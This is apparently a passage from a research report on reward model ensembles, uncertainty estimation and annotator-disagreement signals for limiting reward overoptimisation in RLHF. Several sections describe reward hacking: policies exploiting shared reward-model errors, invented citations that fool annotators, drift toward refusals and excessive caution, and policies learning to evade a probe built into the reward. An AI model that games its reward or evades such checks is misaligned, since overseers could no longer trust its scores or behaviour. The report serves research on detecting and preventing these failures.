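The simplest way to build an ensemble is to repeat the training with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models this way on identical data. The seed affected only the initial weights of the scalar head and the order of the examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

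Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining, so most use cheaper methods. *RewardUQ* compares four of them.

| Method | What varies between members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 neural networks, each with two layers of 128 units | One frozen language model and its hidden state |
| Low-rank adapters | Eight sets of small added weights, each with its own linear head | The original weights, but not the hidden state |
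| Dropout | 20 random choices of which entries of the hidden state to switch off | One model trained with DPO, which supplies an implicit reward |
| Laplace approximation | The weights of one linear head, treated as uncertain | One frozen language model and its hidden state |

For the first three methods, the spread is the standard deviation of the members' scores,

u = √( Σ_k (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ),

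where K is the number of members, r_k is the score from member k and r̄ is the average.

This formula can give a misleading result because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on margins. One member might score the two necklace answers at 3 and 2, and another might score them at 13 and 12. Both margins are 1, but the spread of each answer's score is 7.1. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the square of r(A) + r(B), which keeps each pair of scores centred near zero, and *RewardUQ* does the same for its small heads and adapters. Measuring the spread of the margins would also avoid the problem.

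### Heads that share a hidden state

When all the heads take the same hidden state as input, their spread is a function of that state. Suppose each head is linear, with weights w_k, and let z = h_A − h_B. Head k gives the pair a margin of w_k · z, and the variance of these margins is

u² = zᵀSz,

where S is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. This is a weighted sum of products of the entries of z, which are among the features suggested earlier for a disagreement probe. The difference is that researchers would fit a probe's weights to annotator splits, while S depends on how the heads happened to differ after training. With five linear heads, the spread also responds to at most four directions in z.

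Linear heads trained to convergence on the same labels, with the usual penalty on large weights, all end up with the same weights because the loss has a single minimum. Their spread is then zero for every response, even one unlike the training data. *RewardUQ* instead penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting point. The data do not change the weights in directions where the training pairs never differ, so the heads keep their random differences there. A wide spread then indicates that a response is unlike the training data.

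The Laplace approximation reaches a similar result without training several heads. It treats the trained weights as the peak of a bell-shaped distribution and uses the curvature of the loss at that peak to estimate how far the weights could move while still fitting the data. The spread for a response is

u = √(hᵀH⁻¹h), with H = Σ σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) zzᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the training pairs, m is a pair's margin, λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. The spread is small along directions in which many training pairs differ and large along directions in which few do. (*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty of the same inverse-matrix form during policy training.)

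Under this formula, the Laplace spread has little to do with disagreement. A contested pair with a margin of 0 enters H with a weight of 0.25, while a clear-cut pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.045, so training on contested pairs reduces the spread more than training on clear-cut ones. *RewardUQ* omits the weights to save computation. H then depends only on the texts of the pairs, because reversing a vote leaves zzᵀ unchanged, as it did in PCA, and the spread would be the same whether annotators were unanimous or evenly divided.

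*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a version of the Laplace approximation for low-rank adapters. This version leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged, and *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) used it for best-of-N selection.

### Five models that agree people are divided

The spread of an ensemble shrinks as the training data grow, even if people disagree just as much. Suppose people split evenly over a certain kind of pair, and five reward models each learn from a separate sample of 10,000 votes on such pairs. The best margin is 0, and sampling error would typically move each model's margin by about 0.02, so the five models would give nearly the same margin despite the even split. With only 16 votes each, the typical error would be 0.5.

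The table applies the variance decomposition from the beginning of the report to three sets of margins.

| Situation | Five margins | Average prediction | Spread of margins | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided people, plentiful data | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Unfamiliar kind of pair | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 50% | 1.58 | 0.079 | 0.171 |
| Nearly unanimous people, plentiful data | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

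The ensemble's spread is the same for the pair that divides people evenly as for the pair on which they nearly all agree. The two pairs differ in their average prediction, which a single reward model could have supplied. For the unfamiliar pair, even the "aleatoric" figure is only a guess, since the training data offers no good evidence about how people would vote.

*RewardUQ* keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that a fixed reward underlies the votes, so it treats all uncertainty about the reward itself as epistemic. Mean-and-variance models drop this assumption and let the reward vary.

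Real ensembles do not fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty. When Coste and colleagues reversed a random 25% of their training labels, the variance between members was much higher from the start of policy training. The members had gone through the data five times and had probably fitted the wrong labels in different ways. So inconsistent votes can widen the spread when data are limited. But the researchers reversed labels at random across the whole dataset, so the experiment does not show that the spread is wider on the pairs that divide people.

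Some researchers use both signals. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studies models that score each step of a solution. It chooses which examples to label by combining the spread across several heads with the uncertainty of the predictions themselves, and reports that the two complement each other. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses separate terms for ensemble spread and variability among annotators, though in control tasks rather than with language models.

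### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

*RewardUQ* tests whether the confidence of the four methods that need less compute is justified. Each method gives a response a range of plausible scores, r ± βu, where β is a chosen multiplier. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' ranges do not overlap, and as true if the preferred response has the higher score.

The developers combine these into a ranking score. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of those that are confident. Then

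ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 60 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, 5 of them confidently. Its ranking score is 60/84 − 5/36, or about 0.58.

They also measure calibration. If a model predicts 70% for a group of pairs, its preferred response should win about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual win rates. For the upper and lower bounds on each prediction, they count only violations, such as a lower bound of 70% for pairs where the preferred response wins 60% of the time. A range from 0% to 100% would have no calibration error, so this measure is useful only alongside one that rewards confidence.

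*RewardUQ* started the methods from either general Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork reward models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. It then trained these models on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench.

The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the developers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, and the expected calibration error usually stayed below 0.10. Results were generally good, but the bounds from the small heads became much less reliable on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

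Starting from a reward model helped most with methods that kept the hidden state fixed. On a general language model, those methods, the small heads and the Laplace approximation, did worse than adapters and dropout, which could change the layers below. Reward training seems to make information about preferences easier to read from the hidden state, although the Skywork models' 26 million extra comparisons may explain much of the advantage.

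These results reveal little about annotator disagreement, because each pair in the test has one correct answer. The "unconfident" category also mixes pairs that divide people with pairs that are unfamiliar to the ensemble. If an ensemble has learned from plentiful data that people are evenly divided on a pair, it gives both responses the same score, so their ranges overlap however narrow they are, and the pair counts as unconfident. Ranges can also overlap when every member gives the same margin. If each response's score has a spread of 1 and β is 2, the ranges overlap unless the scores differ by more than 4, so they overlap even if every member scores A exactly 1 point above B.

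### Ensembles and overoptimisation

Earlier researchers had used ensembles of language reward models to choose which comparisons to label. Coste and colleagues were the first to use ensembles to stop a policy from exploiting one reward model's mistakes. They used the same kind of simulation as Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They compared three ways to combine five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

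Suppose four members score a response at 2 and one scores it at 7. The mean is 3, the minimum is 2, and the penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 1. If all five members score another response at 2.5, the first response ranks higher under the mean, but the second ranks higher under the other two rules. A policy that had found a flaw in one member would therefore gain from it only under the mean.

In best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by as much as 30% when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were reversed. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty still needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single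 reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited its performance.

With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. One would expect this growth if the policy was moving towards responses that some members overrated.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula,

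r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average is over the possible rewards and β is here the weight of the KL penalty. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as it shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the minimum. The variance penalty comes from cutting off a series expansion, with λ = 1/(2β). The cut-off can matter a lot. For the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 with β = 1, the full formula gives 2.22, while the variance penalty gives 1. The variance penalty is harsh here because it treats one unusually high score like one unusually low score.

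Sharing most of the network between ensemble members does not necessarily weaken the protection against reward overoptimisation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a reward model with three linear heads gave about the same gold score under PPO as three separate reward models.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. Their 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarisation dataset averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

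Ensembles helped, especially those with different pretraining seeds. In best-of-N selection on the summarisation task, summaries chosen using a single reward model scored higher than those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a separate, larger reward model. This win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for one that varied the pretraining seed.

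Even those ensembles shared errors. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data, preferred or rejected, were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members rewarded all these changes, so their spread did not reveal the errors.

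Length and format are also among the most common causes of disagreement in the contested pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined. If slightly more annotators prefer the longer answer, each member of the ensemble can learn to reward length, and the members' scores will agree even though the annotators are divided.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into regions where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

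When ensemble members share errors, averaging removes less of the error and the spread understates it. Suppose each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The average of K members then has error variance s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), while the expected variance between members is s²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, averaging five members reduces the error variance by only 16%, and the expected variance between members is only a fifth of a single member's error variance.

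Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its members' average reward approaches the policy trained on the expected reward of a randomly drawn member. That policy is the best achievable one if the expected reward is correct, but if the members share a bias, adding more of them makes the policy converge on that bias. They did not test ensembles experimentally.

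The spread also may not identify missing data well. If it did, collecting labels where members disagree should be especially useful. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a negative result for selecting preference data by disagreement between evaluators. It notes a similar result from Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

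### Ensembles fitted to the votes

An ensemble can represent disagreement between people if that is what its developers train it to do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call an ensemble pairwise calibrated when the share of its members that prefer A to B matches the share of people who do. Members can have different weights α_j, which add up to 1, so the predicted share is

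p̂ = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if member j scores A higher and 0 otherwise. For an evenly divided pair, members with half the total weight should now favour each response, instead of all giving a margin of 0.

Such an ensemble can also match votes that no single set of scores fits. For example, three equally weighted reward models, one for each annotator's ranking, exactly reproduce every two-thirds majority in the earlier cycle.

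Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with every vote share known. Halpern and colleagues prove, however, that about 1/ε members are enough to bring the mean squared error down to ε, and they build the ensemble one member at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the vote shares, using squared error.
2. For each pair, compute the remaining error, ε = p − p̂, where p is the actual vote share.
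3. Train another reward model so that σ(m), the logistic function of its margin, is as close as possible to ε.
4. Add it to the ensemble, recalculate all the weights, and return to step 2.

For the necklace pair, the first model scores the long answer higher, so p̂ = 1, p = 0.75 and ε = −0.25. Since σ(m) cannot be negative, training pushes the next model towards the short answer. Weighted by 0.75 and 0.25, the two models together match the vote.

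Oddly, though, the published loss depends on which answer the data list first. If the short answer comes first, then p = 0.25, p̂ = 0 and ε = 0.25, so the next model also learns to prefer the long answer, giving the short one a 25% chance. Training on both orders of every pair would fix this, because the best probability for the long answer would then be 25% (½ − 0.25) in either order.

The researchers built ensembles of eight models from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets. They compared each ensemble's error with the lowest possible error for a single model that gives only yes-or-no answers. When annotators split three to one on a pair, for example, the best such model predicts 100% instead of 75%, a squared error of 0.0625. Ensembles of two to four models had lower error than the single-model minimum on held-out prompts in all four datasets, and improvement slowed after about six models.

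Even predicting 50% for every pair beats the limit on average when the average majority share is below 75%. If a share p of annotators prefers the more popular response in a pair, the best yes-or-no model has an error of (1 − p)² on that pair. Predicting 50% has an error of (p − ½)², which is lower by ¾ − p.

| Dataset | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Advantage of always predicting 50% over the limit |
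|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

On MultiPref, two equally weighted models that always disagreed would predict 50% for every pair and easily beat the limit without identifying any contested pairs. The result means more on Reddit TL;DR, where predicting 50% falls well short of the limit. It also falls slightly short on PersonalLLM, but the votes there come from other reward models, not people. A stronger comparison would use the probabilities from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, since such a model can already fit a three-to-one vote with a margin of log 3.

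The members learned to rank responses differently. When ranking answers to whether the Bible is based on facts, one member favoured a single short sentence, while others favoured longer explanations of its religious role. But these members need not correspond to real groups of readers, since many different populations produce the same vote shares. Members may also disagree about an unfamiliar pair of responses only because they generalise differently, so even here their disagreement does not always mean that people disagree.

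Halpern and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of every ensemble member, so their results do not show what an existing reward model's hidden states contain. To find out, researchers could freeze one reward model and fit several linear heads to the vote shares in the same way. If the split between those heads predicted annotator disagreement on new prompts, the shared hidden state must have contained information about that disagreement.

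## Using disagreement signals while optimising a policy

A disagreement detector flags responses, or pairs of responses, that people would disagree about. But a developer who is training a policy usually wants to know whether the reward is exploitable, meaning that the policy could raise its score without getting any better.

| | People agree | People split |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reward | A correct one-line answer scores above a wrong one | The long necklace answer scores 1.10 above the short one, which matches a three-to-one vote |
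| Exploitable reward | Invented citations convince every annotator, so the reward model learns to favour them | Readers differ over long answers, and the reward model adds to the score for every extra paragraph |

The invented citations are the hardest case. Annotators who cannot spot them vote unanimously, so there is no split for a probe to predict. There is also no split when the reward model overrates something that every reader would dislike. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's simulation produced overoptimisation without any disagreement. For the necklace pair, a flag would be correct but would not show that the score was wrong, and the developer would still have to decide whose taste to serve.

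A disagreement detector therefore helps against overoptimisation only if exploitable rewards are more common among contested responses than among the rest. If 15% of responses are contested and exploitable rewards are equally common in both groups, a perfect disagreement detector would find 15% of the exploitable rewards, the same share that flagging 15% of responses at random would find. Exploitable rewards seem likely to be more common among contested responses, because a small bias in the reward model can decide the winner when the votes are nearly even, but nobody appears to have measured this.

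### Ranking responses by their worst plausible reward

A distributional reward model allows a developer to rank responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward instead of the mean. This is called risk-averse scoring. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the q-quantile is

r_q = μ + Φ⁻¹(q)σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At q = 0.01, this is μ − 2.33σ, so a response over which people differ widely loses a lot.

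Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this without training a policy. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, each with one safe response and one harmful one. They measured how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it scored the more helpful response to ordinary prompts higher.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
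|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best risk-averse model preferred the harmful response about half as often as the ordinary model trained on the same labels (13.4% against 25.1%). Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked responses by the mean, so the whole improvement comes from using the low quantile. The best risk-averse model was two points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model.

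This method is unusually well suited to jailbreaks because the two labelling instructions conflict over the harmful answer, which widens its score distribution. A response that fooled annotators under both instructions would have a narrow distribution, so scoring it by the low quantile would not penalise it much.

Fang and colleagues trained Llama policies with 1 billion parameters. Their reward models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on MultiPref. They graded the results with UltraRM-13B, a larger reward model, instead of human judges. In best-of-N selection from up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, the reward models with two quality thresholds chose better responses than the others. Ranking by lower quantiles raised the average grade further.

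Fang and colleagues also ran PPO on 20,000 prompts. Policies trained against the threshold models kept their high grades throughout, while grades soon fell for policies trained against the plain mean-and-variance model or the Bradley-Terry model with majority labels. The researchers do not report the same rapid decline for the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. Predicting a variance was evidently not enough to prevent overoptimisation, and keeping the minority votes may have helped more.

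They report the low-quantile results only for best-of-N, so the PPO runs are not evidence that penalising spread helps when a policy trains against the penalty. The threshold labels also came from stronger models, which could explain the better rewards. UltraRM gives each response a single score, so we cannot tell from its grades whether people would have disagreed about the rejected responses. Choosing the best of 64 responses is also mild optimisation, moving the policy by a KL divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500 in Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiments.

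Best-of-N is also unaffected by the scale of each prompt's rewards, which votes don't determine. Doubling every mean and standard deviation for one prompt doubles all its quantiles, so the same response still ranks first. In PPO, doubling a prompt's rewards would give that prompt more influence on the policy.

### An experiment in which annotators disagree at the traps

Singha trained agents with a signal taken directly from annotator disagreement, but in small simulated worlds. In the simplest, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. On the way is a trap that pays 4 points but counts against the agent's true objective. Three simulated annotators rate each action. One is steady, one finds the trap mildly appealing, and one rates the trap erratically. The agent chooses the action with the highest

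J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average of several estimates of the action's value, σ_m is the spread of those estimates and σ_h is the spread of the annotators' ratings. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

An ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting by the annotators' spread alone reduced this to 9 visits, discounting by the spread of the value estimates alone reduced it to 4, and using both reduced it to almost zero. Calculating both spreads without applying the discount left the count at 13.5.

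The simulation's design makes this success likely, because the erratic annotator is erratic at the trap. Singha explicitly assumes that the average error in the reward is bounded by a function that rises with both kinds of uncertainty, meaning that exploitable rewards are the ones that people or models disagree about. If the trap had fooled all three annotators equally, their spread there would have been zero.

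Although the agent avoided the trap, its true return was still negative, improving from −19.8 to −4.0. Singha reports that the gap between observed and true return shrank by 95.9%, to 3.2. But the average observed return was 9.1, which is 13.1 above the true return, so the reduction is closer to 83%.

The formula would need to be changed for use with a language reward model. Dividing a negative value by a number above 1 brings it closer to zero, so an action worth −4 with a denominator of 2 gets a score of −2, and uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Singha's guarantees cover only values of zero or more, but a Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the margins unchanged but could change which response has the highest J. Subtracting a penalty instead of dividing avoids this problem.

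### Signals from the hidden state

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes a detector of reward hacking, meaning responses that earn high rewards without being good. The researchers add a bottleneck to the reward model, which compresses the hidden state into a vector s, and they penalise any information in s that does not help to predict the preference label. They then proceed as follows:

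1. Compute s for many responses from the starting policy, and record their mean m and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each new response, compute the Mahalanobis distance D = √((s − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − m)), which counts a deviation as large if the starting responses rarely vary in that direction.
3. Flag the response if a distance this large would occur less than 1% of the time among the starting responses, assuming these are normally distributed.
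4. Track the share of flagged responses during training, and stop or adjust the training if it rises sharply.

The researchers also used PPO to train four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, subtracting a multiple of D from the reward. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked, meaning overcautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive, had much larger distances than the rest. When GPT-4 compared Llama-2 policies trained with and without the distance penalty, the penalised policy won 39.2% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost 16.3%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it won 28.6% and lost 27.6%.

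This distance does not measure disagreement. People split over the two necklace answers, but both could lie near the centre of the starting responses. An invented citation that everyone believes could lie far from it, so the detector may catch some exploitable rewards that a disagreement probe would miss. But it would also flag an answer that was unusual because it was so good.

The detector also does not work on an ordinary reward model. In a plot of one such model's hidden states, the outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The bottleneck that makes the detector work may be bad for a disagreement probe, since it tends to remove information that does not help to predict the label.

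Huo and colleagues use distances between hidden states to measure confidence in a reward. For each quality in MRMBench, such as harmlessness, they group hidden states by label and find the centre of each group. They then measure the distance from a new response's hidden state to each centre, and take a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. They report that using this measure to align a policy raised its win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.2 points over the baseline. Unlike the bottleneck method, this measure works with existing reward models. A hidden state near the "verbose" centre shows that the response resembles other verbose ones, but researchers would need interventions to tell whether verbosity changed the score, and annotators to tell whether readers differ over it.

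The most carefully controlled policy experiment with hidden states comes from Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*. They work with group-based reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt, here eight. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average and makes the responses that beat it more likely. Li and colleagues first smooth the scores, so that responses with similar hidden states get similar rewards. The new scores x minimise

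Σ_i (x_i − r_i)² + λ Σ_{i<j} K_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

where r_i is the original score and K_ij is near 1 when the hidden states of responses i and j are close and near 0 when they are far apart. Suppose three responses score 3, 0 and 0, the first two have almost identical hidden states, and the third is far from both. With λ = 1, the new scores are 2, 1 and 0. The second response gains because it resembles a response that scored well.

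Smoothing based on the hidden states of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model raised a Qwen policy's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 51.5% to 57.8%, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Using differences in score instead of hidden states gave about the same result as no smoothing. Using the policy's own hidden states helped somewhat. Assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong responses produced a worse policy than no smoothing. The gain therefore depended on information in the reward model's hidden states that was missing from its scores.

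That information need not concern disagreement, and Li and colleagues did not use annotator votes, but their method suggests a way to use a disagreement probe. A developer could set K_ij to the probe's estimate of the chance that responses i and j are contested. Smoothing would then pull the two scores together, and training would push the policy less towards one side of the disagreement. A detector that works on pairs could also be used this way during training, since each group of eight responses contains 28 pairs.

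### What a present detector would deliver

The best disagreement detector discussed so far is Zhang, Wang and colleagues' five-way classifier, with an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, where annotators firmly disagree on 15% of pairs. Assume again that the detector's scores for contested and uncontested pairs follow normal curves of equal width. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is then

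d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.648) ≈ 0.54.

If the developer accepts false alarms on 20% of uncontested pairs, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations above the uncontested mean. At that threshold, the detector flags about 38% of contested pairs (1 − Φ(0.84 − 0.54)).

Out of 1,000 pairs, 150 are contested. The detector flags 57 of these and misses the other 93. It also flags 170 of the 850 uncontested pairs, so about 25% of its flags are correct. Flagging pairs at random would be correct 15% of the time, so the detector is only a little better than chance.

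| AUROC | False alarms among uncontested pairs | Contested pairs caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.648 | 20% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.648 | 5% | 13% | 32% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 64% | 36% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 32% | 53% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 83% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 57% | 67% |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be right but misses most contested pairs. Even with an AUROC of 0.80, a third or more of the flags would usually be wrong, because uncontested pairs are much more common. These figures count a flag as right if people disagree about the pair, so the share of flags that reveal an exploitable reward could be higher or lower.

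### Choosing a response to a flag

A developer can penalise a flagged response, drop the pair, ask more annotators or ask the user. With one flag in four correct, the best choice depends largely on how much harm a false alarm does.

A penalty takes the least work to apply because it needs no further human judgments. But even a small penalty can have a large effect. In the ideal trained policy, subtracting u from a response's reward divides its odds relative to an unpenalised response by e^(u/λ), where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Fang and colleagues used a weight of 0.02, so a penalty of 0.1 would divide the odds by about 148. Three-quarters of the flagged pairs would not involve firm disagreement, so a developer would want to scale the penalty to the detector's confidence and keep it small.

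Dropping all 227 flagged pairs would reduce the contested share of the data only from 15% to 12%, and would also remove 170 uncontested pairs. If the developer is training a reward model, removing contested pairs would make it more confident about similar pairs in future, even if the detector were perfect, because contested pairs hold margins down. Dropping a prompt from policy training does not leave the policy neutral on it, because the policy still generalises from other prompts. If it has learned from them to write long answers, it will probably also write a long answer to a dropped prompt about necklaces.

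Asking more annotators is less risky, since a false alarm wastes money but does not distort the reward. Collecting four extra judgments for each flagged pair would take 908 judgments and cover 57 contested pairs, compared with about 34 if the developer chose the same number of pairs at random. The extra judgments would measure the split between annotators more accurately but would not resolve it. They also would not expose an invented citation unless the new annotators had the time or expertise to check it. A policy in training produces new responses much faster than people can judge them, so this works best between rounds of training. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use their distributional models to find the responses with the widest distributions and read them before release.

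Asking the user makes sense when the disagreement comes from something the user knows. Someone choosing a necklace can say whether they want a quick recommendation or a guide, and neither answer has to be best for everyone. Asking would not settle a dispute about safety, because a person who requests dangerous instructions will prefer the response that supplies them. If the assistant asked whenever the detector flagged two candidate answers, it would also interrupt more than a fifth of conversations, usually because of a false alarm.

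### Bland answers and refusals

Penalising spread can favour inoffensive answers over ones that most people prefer. Suppose a frank answer has a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a bland one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two rewards vary independently, about 90% of readers prefer the frank answer. But its 0.01-quantile is −0.49, against 0.30 for the bland answer, so risk-averse scoring at that quantile ranks the bland answer higher. At the 0.05-quantile, the frank answer scores slightly higher.

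Refusing is an obvious way for a policy to avoid the penalty. Excessive caution was one of the kinds of reward hacking that GPT-4 was used to detect in the bottleneck experiments, and the researchers found hacking more common on harmlessness prompts. A penalty that makes refusals score relatively better could make excessive caution more common.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' categorical model lost no accuracy on helpfulness when they switched to risk-averse scoring with the low quantile. That is some reassurance, but the test used ordinary prompts and existing pairs of responses. It did not include innocent requests that sound dangerous, where Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless reward models nearly always made the wrong choice, and it involved no policy that could learn to refuse. A developer could measure refusals on such requests during training and relax the quantile if they increased. It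 would also make sense to use a strict quantile only where a bad answer could do serious harm, such as for a question about explosives but not one about choosing a necklace.

### Old probes and new responses

A probe learns from the responses that annotators voted on, but training moves the policy towards higher-scoring responses, which may differ from those. Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant, for example, came to write far more lists than the preference data contained. A probe trained on that data would have had few lists to learn from and might misjudge how much people disagree about them. Ahdritz and colleagues' uncertainty probes lost some accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text, even though that text had not been optimised against a reward model.

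The natural remedy is to collect new votes during training and refit the probe. Even checking whether the existing probe still works takes a fair amount of data. Collecting four votes on each of 500 new pairs takes 2,000 judgments. If 75 of those pairs are contested, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04. A sample of that size would reveal a fall from 0.65 to 0.50 but could easily miss a fall to 0.60.

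Distance from the starting responses could help the developer decide when to collect new votes. If a response is far from anything in the probe's training data, the developer can treat the probe's prediction as unknown instead of as evidence that people agree. This would need a distance measure that works in the reward model's own hidden states. The bottleneck researchers failed with an ordinary reward model, which suggests that such a measure may be hard to find.

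### When the policy trains against the signal

Putting a probe into the reward gives the policy an incentive to fool it. Suppose a linear probe estimates from a single hidden state how much a response will divide people, and the developer subtracts λ times its output p · h from the reward. The new reward is

w · h + b − λ(p · h) = (w − λp) · h + b.

A disagreement probe used as a penalty is another scalar head. It may be better than the original, but the policy can exploit it in the same way. If the probe has learned that long answers divide people, the policy can escape the penalty by shortening a divisive answer without making it less divisive. Similarly, when Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised length, they got shorter but overconfident answers.

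Singha's agents had no learned predictor to exploit, because the annotators' ratings went directly into the discount. With language models, a policy produces too many responses for people to rate each one, so a developer has to rely on a predictor.

The available experiments suggest that hidden-state signals do not always fail quickly. In Li and colleagues' runs with two policies, smoothing outperformed the ordinary algorithm at every checkpoint tested. In the bottleneck experiments, policies trained with the distance penalty kept their win rates, while the win rates of those trained on an ordinary reward model declined. The low share of outliers under that penalty is weaker evidence, since the penalty directly discourages outliers. Neither group tested whether a disagreement detector still worked at the end of training.

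A developer could guard against this by training a second probe on different annotators and responses and keeping it out of the reward. If the first probe flagged fewer responses as training went on but the second did not, the policy would probably be evading the first. The two probes might share a weakness, as members of an ensemble often do, so the developer would still need to collect human votes on a sample of the policy's latest responses.
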